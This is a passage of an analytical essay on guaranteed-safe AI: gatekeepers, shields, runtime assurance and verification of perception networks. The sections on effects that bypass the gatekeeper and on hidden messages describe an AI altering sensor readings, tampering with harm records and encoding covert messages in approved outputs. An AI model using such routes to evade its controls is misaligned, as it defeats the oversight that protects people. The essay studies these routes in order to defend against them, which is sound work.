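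Other parts of the same entry describe the proposal correctly. One table lists a verifier that checks the outputs of frontier models. The entry also quotes Dalrymple explaining that the frontier model must submit a proof certificate for a simple, human-audited algorithm to check, and it names the world model as the main bottleneck. So the misreading looks like careless compilation and is poor evidence of what any expert believes. The estimate itself is the product of three guesses.

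*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argued that formal verification won't produce strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term. In the comments, a reader asked Omohundro whether he was claiming one could prove that a system like the human brain would always do something safe. The reader saw predicting a complex set of neural networks as one of two enormous obstacles. Omohundro answered that he wanted to make infrastructure, including software, hardware and cryptography, safe against attacks by AI. The reader had taken that to be the aim of his earlier paper with Tegmark, but thought the newer writing might extend it to "actually verifying safe behavior from the AGI". The reader had evidently followed the subject but still wasn't sure what the proposal was meant to verify.

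Dickson's main objections are that nobody can model the physical world precisely enough, that the necessary data about its starting state doesn't exist, and that AI will help with these problems too late. He doesn't rest his case on the size of networks. The misreading shows slightly in a further objection, that a user who receives a proof that a chatbot is harmless couldn't tell whether it describes the chatbot they are using. Here Dickson assumes that someone issues a certificate once for a whole AI. If each output came with its own proof, a user could check the proof against the output without knowing which AI had produced them, though they would still need to trust the checker. Ammann could have made this reply, but instead accepts Dickson's assumption and suggests using cryptography to tie the certificate to a particular system.

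Some evidence also suggests that the misreading is uncommon. Ammann collected objections from private conversations and social media, as well as from Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, and sorted the most common and substantive ones under six headings. The size of neural networks isn't among them and comes up only in the footnote, which Ammann introduces as an aside.

### What the 2024 paper says the verifier checks

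Readers who do make the mistake have some excuse, because Dalrymple and colleagues describe the thing that gets verified in several different ways.

| Part of the paper | What the guarantee or check covers |
| --- | --- |
| Abstract | "the AI" |
| Opening of the section that defines the approach | An AI agent together with other physical, hardware and software components |
| Definition 3.1 | "the AI system" |
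| Explanation after the definition | The AI system "or its output" |
| Scale of verifiers, levels 4 to 7 | Mostly the AI's responses to test inputs, sometimes its internal states as well |
| Comparison with methods of confining an AI | Any output |
| Appendix B | A policy |

The scale of verifiers is probably the part of the proposal that most suggests network verification. Level 4 is black-box fuzzing, in which an automated tool feeds inputs to the system and uses its responses to choose new inputs that might fool it. At level 5, the tool also examines the system's internal states and tries to flip particular internal structures. Level 7 may add adversarial gradient optimisation, which uses the network's gradients to search for bad inputs. Engineers apply all these methods to a trained network, so a reader will naturally assume that the proofs at levels 9 and 10 are about the network too.

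A passage on costs gives the same impression. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once good specifications and scalable methods exist, developers could verify new AI systems against them at a much lower marginal cost. This suggests that each new model is itself certified. A new model would not need its own certificate if a gatekeeper checked its outputs.

The formal definition in Appendix B is also ambiguous, though less obviously. Its verifier takes a policy, not a single output. If a trained network chooses the actions, the policy seems most obviously to be that network, but it could also be the network combined with a gatekeeper and a backup controller, since the combination also turns observations into actions. In that case, the proof might assume nothing about what the network outputs. This second reading fits the opening of the definition section, which gives the guarantee to the agent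 and the other components together, but the paper doesn't explain the connection.

The proposal also leaves open when the check takes place. Its comparison with confinement methods says that a core feature of the approach is that the verifier must approve any output before it reaches the world. A footnote to that sentence adds that both static and runtime verification count. Static verification happens before the system starts working, so it has to cover all the outputs the system might later produce. Runtime verification happens during operation and can deal with outputs as they come.

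Some of the authors' other work also connects the proposal to neural networks. Clark Barrett, one of the seventeen, co-wrote the Reluplex paper. The bibliography of *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) also lists him as a co-author of Marabou, a framework for verifying deep neural networks, and of a method for making network verifiers produce proofs. Sanjit Seshia has long worked on verifying systems with learned parts. Drawing on that work, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend building simplified descriptions of neural networks that are easier to analyse, and splitting a proof about a whole system into smaller proofs about its components. They also list neural network verification among the related fields.

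However, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* states that a guarantee can hold even if the AI remains uninterpretable, and it takes no position on how the AI is produced. The paper also discusses a plan to extract a readable policy from a trained network and prove safety properties of that policy directly. It classes this plan as an alternative to guaranteed-safe AI because the plan doesn't use a world model separate from the policy.

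The definition therefore permits a proof about a trained network, as long as the proof also uses a world model. Such a proof might be realistic for networks as small as the ones that advise aircraft. The definition also permits a proof about a larger system that contains the network, or a check on each output. It does not require anyone to verify the weights of a frontier model, so a critic who shows that this is impossible rules out only one of the permitted approaches.

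In a footnote, Ammann overcorrects by excluding all guarantees about large AI models. The paper does not exclude them, and elsewhere in the essay Ammann promises auditable assurances that safety properties "are true for a given AI model".

### "Guaranteed" as a promise of zero risk

The name of the approach has caused a separate misunderstanding. Dickson would find the approach much more reasonable if its advocates only wanted formal models for rough estimates of failure rates, but he believes most of them expect proofs that "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex systems in the physical world. Ammann calls this a false dichotomy between certainty and mere estimates.

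Dickson's claim misdescribes the 2024 paper, because Definition 3.1 does not require certainty. The claim is more accurate about Tegmark and Omohundro, who want systems that carry proofs of their own compliance. In his comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro says that a complex system without a formal proof of its safety properties is very likely to be unsafe.

Some supporters dislike the name too. In the same discussion, a researcher who works on guaranteed-safe AI describes it as a source of several "swiss cheese" layers, a safety engineering term for imperfect protections stacked so that their holes are unlikely to line up. If others agree with that description, the researcher writes, then "guaranteed-safe ai is a misnomer".

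Hatfield-Dodds, whom other participants call Zac, also commented there. He thinks that monitoring a system while it runs is an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This would be right if the guarantee were unconditional, but Dalrymple and colleagues offer one relative to a world model, and they want a monitor because that model may be inaccurate. If the monitor detects signs of inaccuracy, a backup system takes over. Still, the word "guarantee" can mislead, since even someone who knows the proposal as well as Hatfield-Dodds does can take it in its everyday sense.

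### Several proposals treated as one

In a comment on Dickson's essay, David Manheim says Dickson criticises the more extreme claims of Tegmark and Omohundro "somewhat reasonably, though very uncharitably". He objects that Dickson then assumes related proposals, especially the one by Dalrymple and colleagues, are essentially the same.

If Manheim is right, Dickson has chosen the weakest version of the view. It would be fine to refute only Tegmark and Omohundro, but Dickson concludes that people who want workable solutions to the most significant AI threats must look beyond formal verification, and that conclusion applies to every version. In his defence, the versions are closely related. Tegmark and Omohundro are core authors on the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which names the pair's earlier proposal as a central example of the approach.

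The dispute over synthetic DNA shows how hard it can be to tell which version of the proposal a critic is attacking. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years. Manheim replies that the proposal was to check narrower questions, and quotes what the 2024 paper says about synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

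Both versions are in the paper. Dalrymple and colleagues list those synthesisers among the easy early tasks. Their longer list of applications also includes a "bioengineering agent" that would verify whether any given sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative bound. Dickson quotes this more ambitious version, so Manheim exaggerates when he says the essay "doesn't engage with the specific proposal at all". But Dickson misstates what the ambitious version would need, because a conservative bound doesn't require a precise prediction. A cruder test, like Ammann's check on viral proteins, might be enough.

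Hatfield-Dodds had a similar disagreement with Omohundro. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to verify formally that their products are safe for humans, which he thinks would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark assumed a list of sequences that people, perhaps a biosafety board, had already judged safe. The machine would only have to refuse to make anything not on the list. If that is right, Hatfield-Dodds misstated the earlier proposal, though his objection applies to something like the bioengineering agent in the later one.

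Hatfield-Dodds argues that advocates make this confusion worse. In a comment under Ammann's essay, he complains that they restrict the approach to closed, well-understood domains when discussing its feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing for its importance. He admits that these claims often come from different people, so he is partly doing what Manheim accuses Dickson of doing. But his complaint also partly applies to the 2024 paper alone, which presents code translation and stabilising the climate as applications of the same approach.

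## How can a system be guaranteed without verifying the network that drives it?

The network can suggest actions while a simpler component decides which of them take effect, and the proof is then about the simpler component. Similarly, a short program can check whether a chess move is legal, even if the move comes from an engine that nobody understands. The rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays well, and Dalrymple and colleagues use this to explain why the world may be easier to model than the AI. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann describes the world model as separate from the AI system.

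### The gatekeeper and the proof by induction

At each step, four things happen:

1. The AI reads the current state and proposes an action.
2. The verifier uses the world model to work out every state that could come next.
3. If all of those states lie in a certain set R, the gatekeeper passes the action.
4. If any of them lies outside R, the gatekeeper discards the action and the backup controller acts instead.

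Every state in R must satisfy the safety specification, and whenever the backup controller acts in R, every next state that the model allows must also be in R. The second condition excludes states that are acceptable now but from which the backup controller can't guarantee safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff at full speed. A metre from the edge, the car is still on solid ground but no action can save it, so the gatekeeper has to step in much earlier.

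Suppose the system starts in R and is still in R after some number of steps. If the AI's next action passes the test, every possible next state is in R by definition. If the action fails, the backup acts, and every possible next state is in R by the second condition. Either way, the system is in R one step later. By induction it is in R at every step, so it never breaks the specification as long as the world behaves as the model allows.

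The proof assumes nothing about what the network proposes, so it would hold even if someone had trained the network to cause as much damage as possible.

The induction also helps answer Dickson's objection that guarantees might cover only short periods. The verifier checks one step ahead, but the guarantee has no time limit, because each step ends in a state from which the system can safely continue. Ammann makes a similar point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

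### The tank, solved

For the water tank, R can be the whole range from 10 to 90. Demand is between 2 and 6 units, so an inflow of a takes the level from h to somewhere between h + a − 6 and h + a − 2. The gatekeeper passes a if

h + a − 2 ≤ 90 and h + a − 6 ≥ 10.

At a level of 85, any inflow up to 7 passes. At 12, any inflow of 4 or more passes, and at 50 every inflow does.

The backup controller sets the inflow to 0 when the level is above 50 and to 10 otherwise. From above 50, the level falls by 2 to 6 units and ends up between 44 and 88. From 50 or below, it rises by 4 to 8 units and ends up between 14 and 58. The backup always keeps the level in R, so the induction applies.

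The network that outputs 10 for every reading floods the tank if it acts alone. The gatekeeper passes its proposals while the level is at or below 82. Above that, the backup shuts off the inflow until the level has dropped far enough for 10 to pass again. Once the level has gone above 82, it stays between 76 and 90 from then on. The control is poor because the valve keeps opening and shutting, but the tank never overflows. The check takes a few additions and comparisons, however many parameters the network has.

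### Shields

R was easy to find in the tank example, but usually a computer has to calculate it. In reinforcement learning, where an AI learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers call this kind of gatekeeper a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by solving a game. The environment chooses what happens, the system chooses actions, and the system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. The algorithm starts with all the safe states and keeps removing any state from which the environment could force the system out of the set, until no such states remain. The shield then allows exactly the actions that keep the system in the remaining set.

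Their own example is also a water tank, with a capacity of 100 litres. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and consumers draw off up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but 6 litres could flow in before the controller may close it again. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and this number depends on the tank model and the specification but not on the learner.

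A shield can list the permitted actions before the learner chooses, or it can replace an unsafe one afterwards. Replacement works even for a network whose weights no longer change. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, it could lead to a violation that no later action would reliably prevent.

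Newer tools make shields easier to build. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) constructs them from data and leaves the choice of learning algorithm open. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the model automatically and computes the shield once, before training, so the user never has to look at the model. This is convenient for the paper's small simulated worlds, whose rules are already in the code, but leaving the model unexamined would defeat much of the purpose of guaranteed-safe AI, which relies on people auditing the model.

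Shielding can make unsafe proposals part of a network's best policy. This can happen when the network proposes an unsafe action, the shield substitutes a safe one, and training credits the reward to the original proposal. The shield therefore can't be removed later on the assumption that the network has learned to act safely.

### Limits on probability need a different argument

The induction works for rules of the form "this never happens". Definition 3.1 also allows limits on the probability of harm, but checking one step at a time isn't enough for those.

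A shield cannot always enforce a limit on the probability of disaster and also leave every safe policy alone. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove this with a small example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. In a version with rooms and doors, suppose the chance of disaster must not exceed 50%. A coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one. An agent that would take the fatal door in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to die. The shield observes only the room that the agent has entered. If it allows the fatal door in both rooms, it lets through the agent that is certain to die. If it blocks the fatal door in either room, it interferes with an agent that would take the fatal door only in that room and was therefore within the limit.

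Many existing shields limit the risk each action may add, but Heck and colleagues show that this does not guarantee any limit on the total risk. One of their replacements, a pessimistic shield, assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in every situation it did not reach. This keeps the total within the limit, but in experiments the shield allowed only the actions that a zero-risk shield would allow. Another, an optimistic shield, assumes the safest behaviour in those situations, so it never blocks a safe policy but can let the total go over the limit.

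Their most promising design starts with a strict shield and adds permissions based on logs of the agent's behaviour, recalculating the worst-case total risk each time. It is safe and noticeably less restrictive, though it may need a lot of logged behaviour. The guarantee holds if the shield changes only between runs, but changing it during a run can let unsafe policies through, even when every version of the shield is safe on its own.

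### Aircraft with two untrusted controllers

The tank's backup controller took two lines to verify, but a fighter jet backup that provably works from every relevant state is much harder to design. The older Simplex architecture needs such a backup, because it switches to a verified controller from an untrusted main one. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, in which computers control machinery), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed the need to verify either controller.

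A decision module stores a plan that it has found to be permanently safe, meaning that the system stays safe if it carries out the plan's commands in order and then repeats the last one forever. At each step the main controller proposes one command, and the backup controller extends it into a full plan. If the new plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the system follows the stored plan.

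The safety proof is again by induction, and it holds whatever the two controllers output. The first stored plan is permanently safe, what remains of a permanently safe plan after one step is also permanently safe, and the system replaces a stored plan only with another permanently safe one.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that start on a circle and fly towards its centre. The backup used neural networks from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system on which Katz and colleagues had tested Reluplex. With three aircraft and the networks alone, two aircraft came within 175 feet of each other. Anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With a decision module that required 1,500 feet of separation, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the decision module kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet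 apart.

So a system can have a safety property even if nobody has proved, or could prove, that its networks have it. However, the result depends on the flight model, and the decision module simulated only one future for each plan, without allowing for disturbances.

### Programs and plans that arrive with proofs

A gatekeeper can also approve a whole program at once. Suppose an AI had written the tank's backup rule and submitted it with the two-case argument above. After checking the argument, the gatekeeper could let the rule run indefinitely without looking at individual inflows. Omohundro wants advanced AI to deliver its work this way, as a program with a proof. Finding a proof may take a lot of work, but the proof has to cover only the submitted program, not everything else the AI might have written.

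*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The agent first writes a structured plan, and a verifier checks it against the rules before the agent calls any tool. If the system later blocks an action, the agent can use the verified plan to continue.

### A bound on harm when the right model is unknown

All these designs start from a supplied world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the weighted list of rival theories in Bengio's plan for a cautious scientist AI.

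To judge an action, the system ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimated risk is the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories gives. Here is a made-up case:

| Theory | Weight | Combined weight so far | Weight as a share of that | Chance of harm |
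| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 30% |
| C | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 2% |

If α is 0.1, the system keeps A and B and puts the risk at 30%. The weighted average over all three theories is only 8.3%, so averaging would have allowed the action under a 10% limit.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds this estimate, provided α is smaller than δ × p, where p is the weight the true theory had before any data came in. The data don't have to be independent samples. If they are, a simpler estimate also works once there is enough data. It is the harm predicted by the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

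The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list with a weight above zero. The bound can also be extremely cautious. If the true theory started with a weight of one in a million and we want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.00000005. The system then has to keep theories with about a twenty-millionth of the total weight. With so many theories, some will probably predict harm from almost anything.

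The paper's experiment has the same problem. An agent chooses among ten options whose rewards depend on ten hidden bits, which gives 1,024 theories. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. In between, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged over the theories. Each theory starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee once α is above about 0.001.

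Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when the limit was 10% per action. A 10% risk in each of the game's 25 rounds adds up to a 93% chance of death. Heck and colleagues later analysed this problem with one-step probability limits.

Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate the weights with neural networks, and they list stopping the agent from finding loopholes in the estimator as an open problem. The induction lets us ignore the network that proposes actions, but not a network inside the gatekeeper.

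### Delay and lost performance

The checks can be fast. Mehmood and colleagues ran their decision module on seven simulated robots and computed every position the robots could reach given errors in their sensors or movements. This took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that checking an agent's actions against explicit rules adds milliseconds per rule. Computing a shield in advance can take longer, and the tests in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) allowed 60 seconds per problem. With stricter shields, the simulated agent in that paper kept further away from high speeds and sharp turns.

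Lost performance is harder to predict. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) compared language-model agents with and without run-time checks on tasks involving customers and databases, and found a persistent gap between safety and capability. This is probably because, as the survey points out, blocking an unsafe action doesn't complete the task safely. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight and then find that the rules forbid the replacement it had planned, leaving the customer without a flight even though each step complied with the rules.

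But some gatekeepers improve performance. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a few small Python checks helped agents complete a larger share of tasks by blocking actions that would have silently corrupted the records and made the task impossible to finish. Soteria completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best competing methods, without violating any rules. In the four-aircraft test, the decision module intervened less than ACAS Xu alone would have. The aircraft passed 1,600 feet apart instead of 5,342 and stayed closer to their direct routes.

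How much a gatekeeper reduces an agent's performance seems to depend largely on what the system does after it blocks an action. An agent that gets a workable alternative may perform just as well, while one that gets only a refusal may be stuck. The results are good evidence that a gatekeeper can work with little loss of performance. But the rules for these software agents mostly concern tool calls and database entries, which a program can read exactly, so the results are weak evidence that anyone can build a useful gatekeeper for a hospital or a power grid.

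### Effects that bypass the gatekeeper

The induction assumes that the AI affects the tank only through the inflow. Suppose the network runs on the same computer as the level sensor and can alter the sensor's readings. If the true level is 88 but the gatekeeper receives a reading of 60, it allows an inflow of 10, and the tank ends up between 92 and 96. Every calculation was correct, but the model left out one way the AI could act.

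Dalrymple and colleagues do not prescribe a particular method of containing the AI, so someone has to close off such routes separately. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running untrusted controllers on their own hardware, mainly so that they can't crash the rest of the system. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related problem with monitoring. When researchers checked recorded attacks on agents against formal rules, the value of the checks depended as much on what the records contained as on what the rules could express, since a monitor can't catch an action that nobody logged.

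Bengio and colleagues also consider tampering with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish a theory that predicts harm from one that predicts *recorded* harm. Their guardrail keeps both theories if α is small enough. It could then reject a first attempt at tampering, if tampering is harmful under the true theory.

### Messages hidden in approved outputs

An output can pass the check and still carry a message. At a level of 50, every inflow from 0 to 10 passes. If the valve moves in steps of 0.1, the AI has 101 settings to choose from, so each choice can encode more than six bits. Such a message can't make the modelled tank overflow, but a person or another program could read it in the valve's records and act on it. A long program or an engineering design could hide a much longer message.

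Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI's solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then either give the one right answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept limiting how much information the choice between solutions can carry. For the tank, allowing only inflows of 0, 5 and 10 would reduce that information to about 1.6 bits.

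Some problems suit the uniqueness requirement well. Every whole number has only one set of prime factors, so an AI that must list them in ascending order cannot hide a message in the list. For the tank, one could require the inflow that brings the middle of the range of possible next levels as close as possible to 50. Only one inflow meets this requirement, but a line of arithmetic can find it, so the AI is no longer needed. Uniqueness is harder to require of programs, because many different programs do the same job and even variable names can carry information. One could require the shortest program that meets the specification, but proving that there is no shorter one is usually hopeless.

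A commenter on Ammann's essay asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet the requirement, and no one who replied gave an estimate. Another pointed out that the AI might convey extra information by answering some questions faster than others. Single bits also add up over many answers, so people would have to limit how often they use the system.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposed a similar idea earlier, a "low-bandwidth Oracle", which is an AI that can only choose from a limited set of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast their approach with such proposals because theirs verifies the output instead of narrowing the channel. With a uniqueness requirement, their approach would have to narrow the channel as well as verify the output.

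### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

The tank always has a safe inflow available. If the model instead allowed demand of up to 12 units per step, a long run of high demand would drain the tank from any starting level, even with the inflow at its maximum of 10. R would then be empty, and no gatekeeper could give an unlimited guarantee, however good the AI was.

A car can pull over, and a drone can land. The F-16s' first stored plan was to fly in circles forever, which in practice gives people time to step in before the fuel runs out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that disabling the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so their sketch of a self-driving car includes a backup with fewer safety rules and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings.

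Their proposed climate agent may have no such backup. If it cooled the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and then stopped suddenly, the suppressed warming would return quickly.

For some outputs, the only safe fallback is to release nothing. The gatekeeper can make up for an unhelpful inflow at the next step, but nobody can recall a published program or a virus that has escaped from a laboratory. Checking one step ahead is of little use for such outputs, because there may be no later chance to intervene. The verifier has to cover all the consequences before release, and the world model has to describe them.

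## Which trained networks would still have to be verified?

Someone has to verify a network, or at least bound its errors, if a wrong answer from it could make the guarantee false. The network that proposes actions doesn't need this, because the gatekeeper rejects bad proposals. But suppose the gatekeeper at the water tank relies on a camera and a trained network to read the gauge. If that network outputs 60 when the level is 88, the tank can overflow, just as it could if an AI had tampered with the sensor.

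A guarantee can depend on a trained network that serves as a controller without a gatekeeper, a perception network that estimates the state of the world, part of the world model, a concept in the safety specification, or part of the proof. In these five cases, critics who point to the limits of network verification are partly right. The limits matter much more in some cases than in others, mainly because only some of these networks can be tiny.

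### Networks whose mistakes only cost time

Many networks in a guaranteed-safe system would never need to be verified. For example, an AI model that searches for proofs might suggest a hundred wrong ones for every right one. That would make the search slow, but the proof checker would reject the wrong ones.

The plan that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch for training such a prover also includes a network that translates ordinary-language statements into formal ones. Its mistakes are more dangerous than the prover's. If it turned "the level stays below 90" into "the level stays below 900", the prover could find a valid proof of the wrong claim, and the proof checker would accept it. People therefore have to read the formal specification themselves, but they don't have to verify the translator.

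### A controller with no gatekeeper

Designers may want a controller to run without a gatekeeper, for example because it has to act faster than a gatekeeper could check its actions. The verifier then has to prove before deployment that the controller keeps the system safe in every state the system could reach. This proof covers the network and the world model together.

For the tank, a network with two hidden units is enough:

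a = ReLU(55 − h) − ReLU(45 − h).

It sets the inflow to 10 when the level is below 45 and to 0 when it is above 55. In between, the inflow is 55 − h. Demand d is between 2 and 6 as before, which leaves three cases:

- From a level between 10 and 45, the level rises by 4 to 8 and ends up between 14 and 53.
- From a level between 45 and 55, the next level is h + (55 − h) − d, or 55 − d, which is between 49 and 53.
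- From a level between 55 and 90, the level falls by 2 to 6 and ends up between 49 and 88.

So the level always stays between 10 and 90, and the tank needs no gatekeeper.

In the middle case, a verifier that analysed the network separately would use only the ranges of the level (45 to 55) and the inflow (0 to 10). It would compute a range of 39 to 63 for the next level, which is six times too wide, because it wouldn't account for the inflow being high only when the level is low. Over many steps, this overestimate can grow until the verifier can't prove anything useful.

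*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) reduces the slack by putting the controller and the equations of motion into one calculation, which keeps the connection between them from step to step. When the bounds are too loose, the algorithm can split either the controller's undecided units or the range of states. This clearly improves on earlier tools, but the paper still describes the leading solvers as unable to handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

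The standard test problems are small. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) used a moving cart, a simplified car with four state variables (two for position, one for steering angle and one for speed), and a simplified aircraft with six state variables that describe only its orientation and rotation. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included a drone that moves in two dimensions and is controlled by a shallow ReLU network.

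Network verification is also part of the research on guaranteed-safe AI. In the British programme that Dalrymple planned, ARIA has asked researchers for languages that can describe neural network controllers, and for certificates showing that a controller combined with a world model meets its specification. One funded project has "Neural Networks Verification" in its title, which could easily give the impression that the whole programme is about verifying networks.

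A designer can usually avoid verifying the controller by adding a gatekeeper, as long as the check is fast enough and there is a safe backup. If someone instead gave a frontier model sole control of a power station and asked for a proof, the objection about network size would apply in full.

### A network that reports the state of the world

A gatekeeper can tolerate some error in its readings. If the network that reads the tank's gauge is never wrong by more than 3 units, the gatekeeper can treat a reading of r as any level from r − 3 to r + 3. It then passes an inflow a only if

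r + 3 + a − 2 ≤ 90 and r − 3 + a − 6 ≥ 10.

The designer still has to prove that the network is never wrong by more than 3 units. To state this formally, someone would have to define the set of all photographs the camera could take when the level is, say, 47, including those with glare, condensation or a spider on the lens. Nobody can write that definition, so better solvers wouldn't make the proof possible.

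One way to avoid this problem is to train another network to generate the images. A benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe joins an image generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has only four inputs, two that describe the aircraft's state and two that vary the picture. A verifier can search four inputs much more thoroughly than tens of thousands of pixels, but the proof then covers only pictures that the generator can produce. The designer still has to ask how well the generator, which is now a learned part of the world model, represents what the camera would see.

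### The TaxiNet study

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues left the network out of the proof and used its measured error rates instead. They studied TaxiNet, a 24-layer network Boeing developed for an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways. The network takes a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's heading angle and its distance from the centreline. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction.

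The researchers divided the positions into five classes and the headings into three. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted its mistakes. When the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network recognised this in 4,748 of 7,035 images, or 67.5%. It was right in 95.7% of the images where the aircraft pointed to one side, but in only 51.6% of those where it pointed to the other.

These percentages replace both the camera and the network in a probabilistic model. At each step, the model starts from the aircraft's true position and heading, draws an estimate of them at the measured rates, runs the controller on that estimate to determine whether to go straight or turn, and moves the aircraft. PRISM, a standard program for analysing such models, then calculates the probability that the aircraft will leave the taxiway within a given number of steps.

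The table of error rates grows with the number of classes and doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so the same method would work for a network a thousand times larger. Answering a question about 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

But the result depends on the test images. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that those conditions don't change. This makes the result a statistical certificate, with the weaknesses of all such certificates. It doesn't cover an attacker who paints a false line on the taxiway.

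Rare errors are a problem even if the images are representative. TaxiNet never placed the aircraft on the right when it was far to the left, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. But only 398 images showed the aircraft far to the left, and an error that happens 0.7% of the time would have about a 6% chance of never appearing in them. The researchers also calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited data, but these too left out any error that the data didn't contain. Calculating them for more than four steps took longer than the two-hour limit.

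The model also treats errors at different moments as independent, which matters for a safeguard the researchers added. The safeguard checks the network's internal values for patterns that often accompany mistakes. If an image fails this check, the system takes another picture, and after ten failures in a row it stops. About 18% of the test images failed. If each picture is an independent draw, ten failures in a row happen about once in 30 million tries. But fog that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next one too.

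*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found a persistent error of this kind in a TaxiNet system. The network mistook a runway marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. The marking stays in view as the aircraft moves, so the network can repeat the mistake at every step. A model that samples errors independently at each step will tend to underestimate the risk of such repeated mistakes.

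The choice of images can hide large differences in a network's accuracy. In a follow-up study, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. Watson and colleagues then calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline during two periods of 20 steps each, assuming it had at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight.

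| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability of straying too far |
| --- | --- |
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure uses a single table of error rates, as the 2023 study did. At least within the model, it is about ten times the true figure for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for the dark.

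Watson and colleagues also derive a bound that holds for any order of lighting conditions. They treat the order as nondeterministic and assign probabilities to the errors within each period. If the probability of failure in any one period is at most ε, and a condition on the aircraft's likely position holds again after each period, the probability of failure over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Someone still has to list the lighting conditions and collect images of each, so the bound wouldn't cover snow if nobody had photographed the taxiway in snow.

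Some designers can avoid a large perception network by choosing a simpler sensor. A float, for example, can measure the level in a tank without any network. The simulated race car in Watson and colleagues' other case study senses its surroundings through 21 laser measurements, and its perception network has just two hidden layers of 128 units. A verifier can handle networks that small, though someone still has to model the laser. But a car in city traffic has to recognise pedestrians and traffic lights, which probably requires a camera and a large network.

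### A learned part of the world model

If the world model is a trained black-box simulator, the verifier has to bound the simulator's predictions for every relevant state and action. This is ordinary network verification, with its usual limits on network size. Someone also has to show that the predictions cover what really happens. Suppose a network forecasts demand on the tank from the weather and the time of day. A verifier might prove that the forecast always lies between 2 and 6, but real demand could still reach 8, and no one could discover this by examining the weights.

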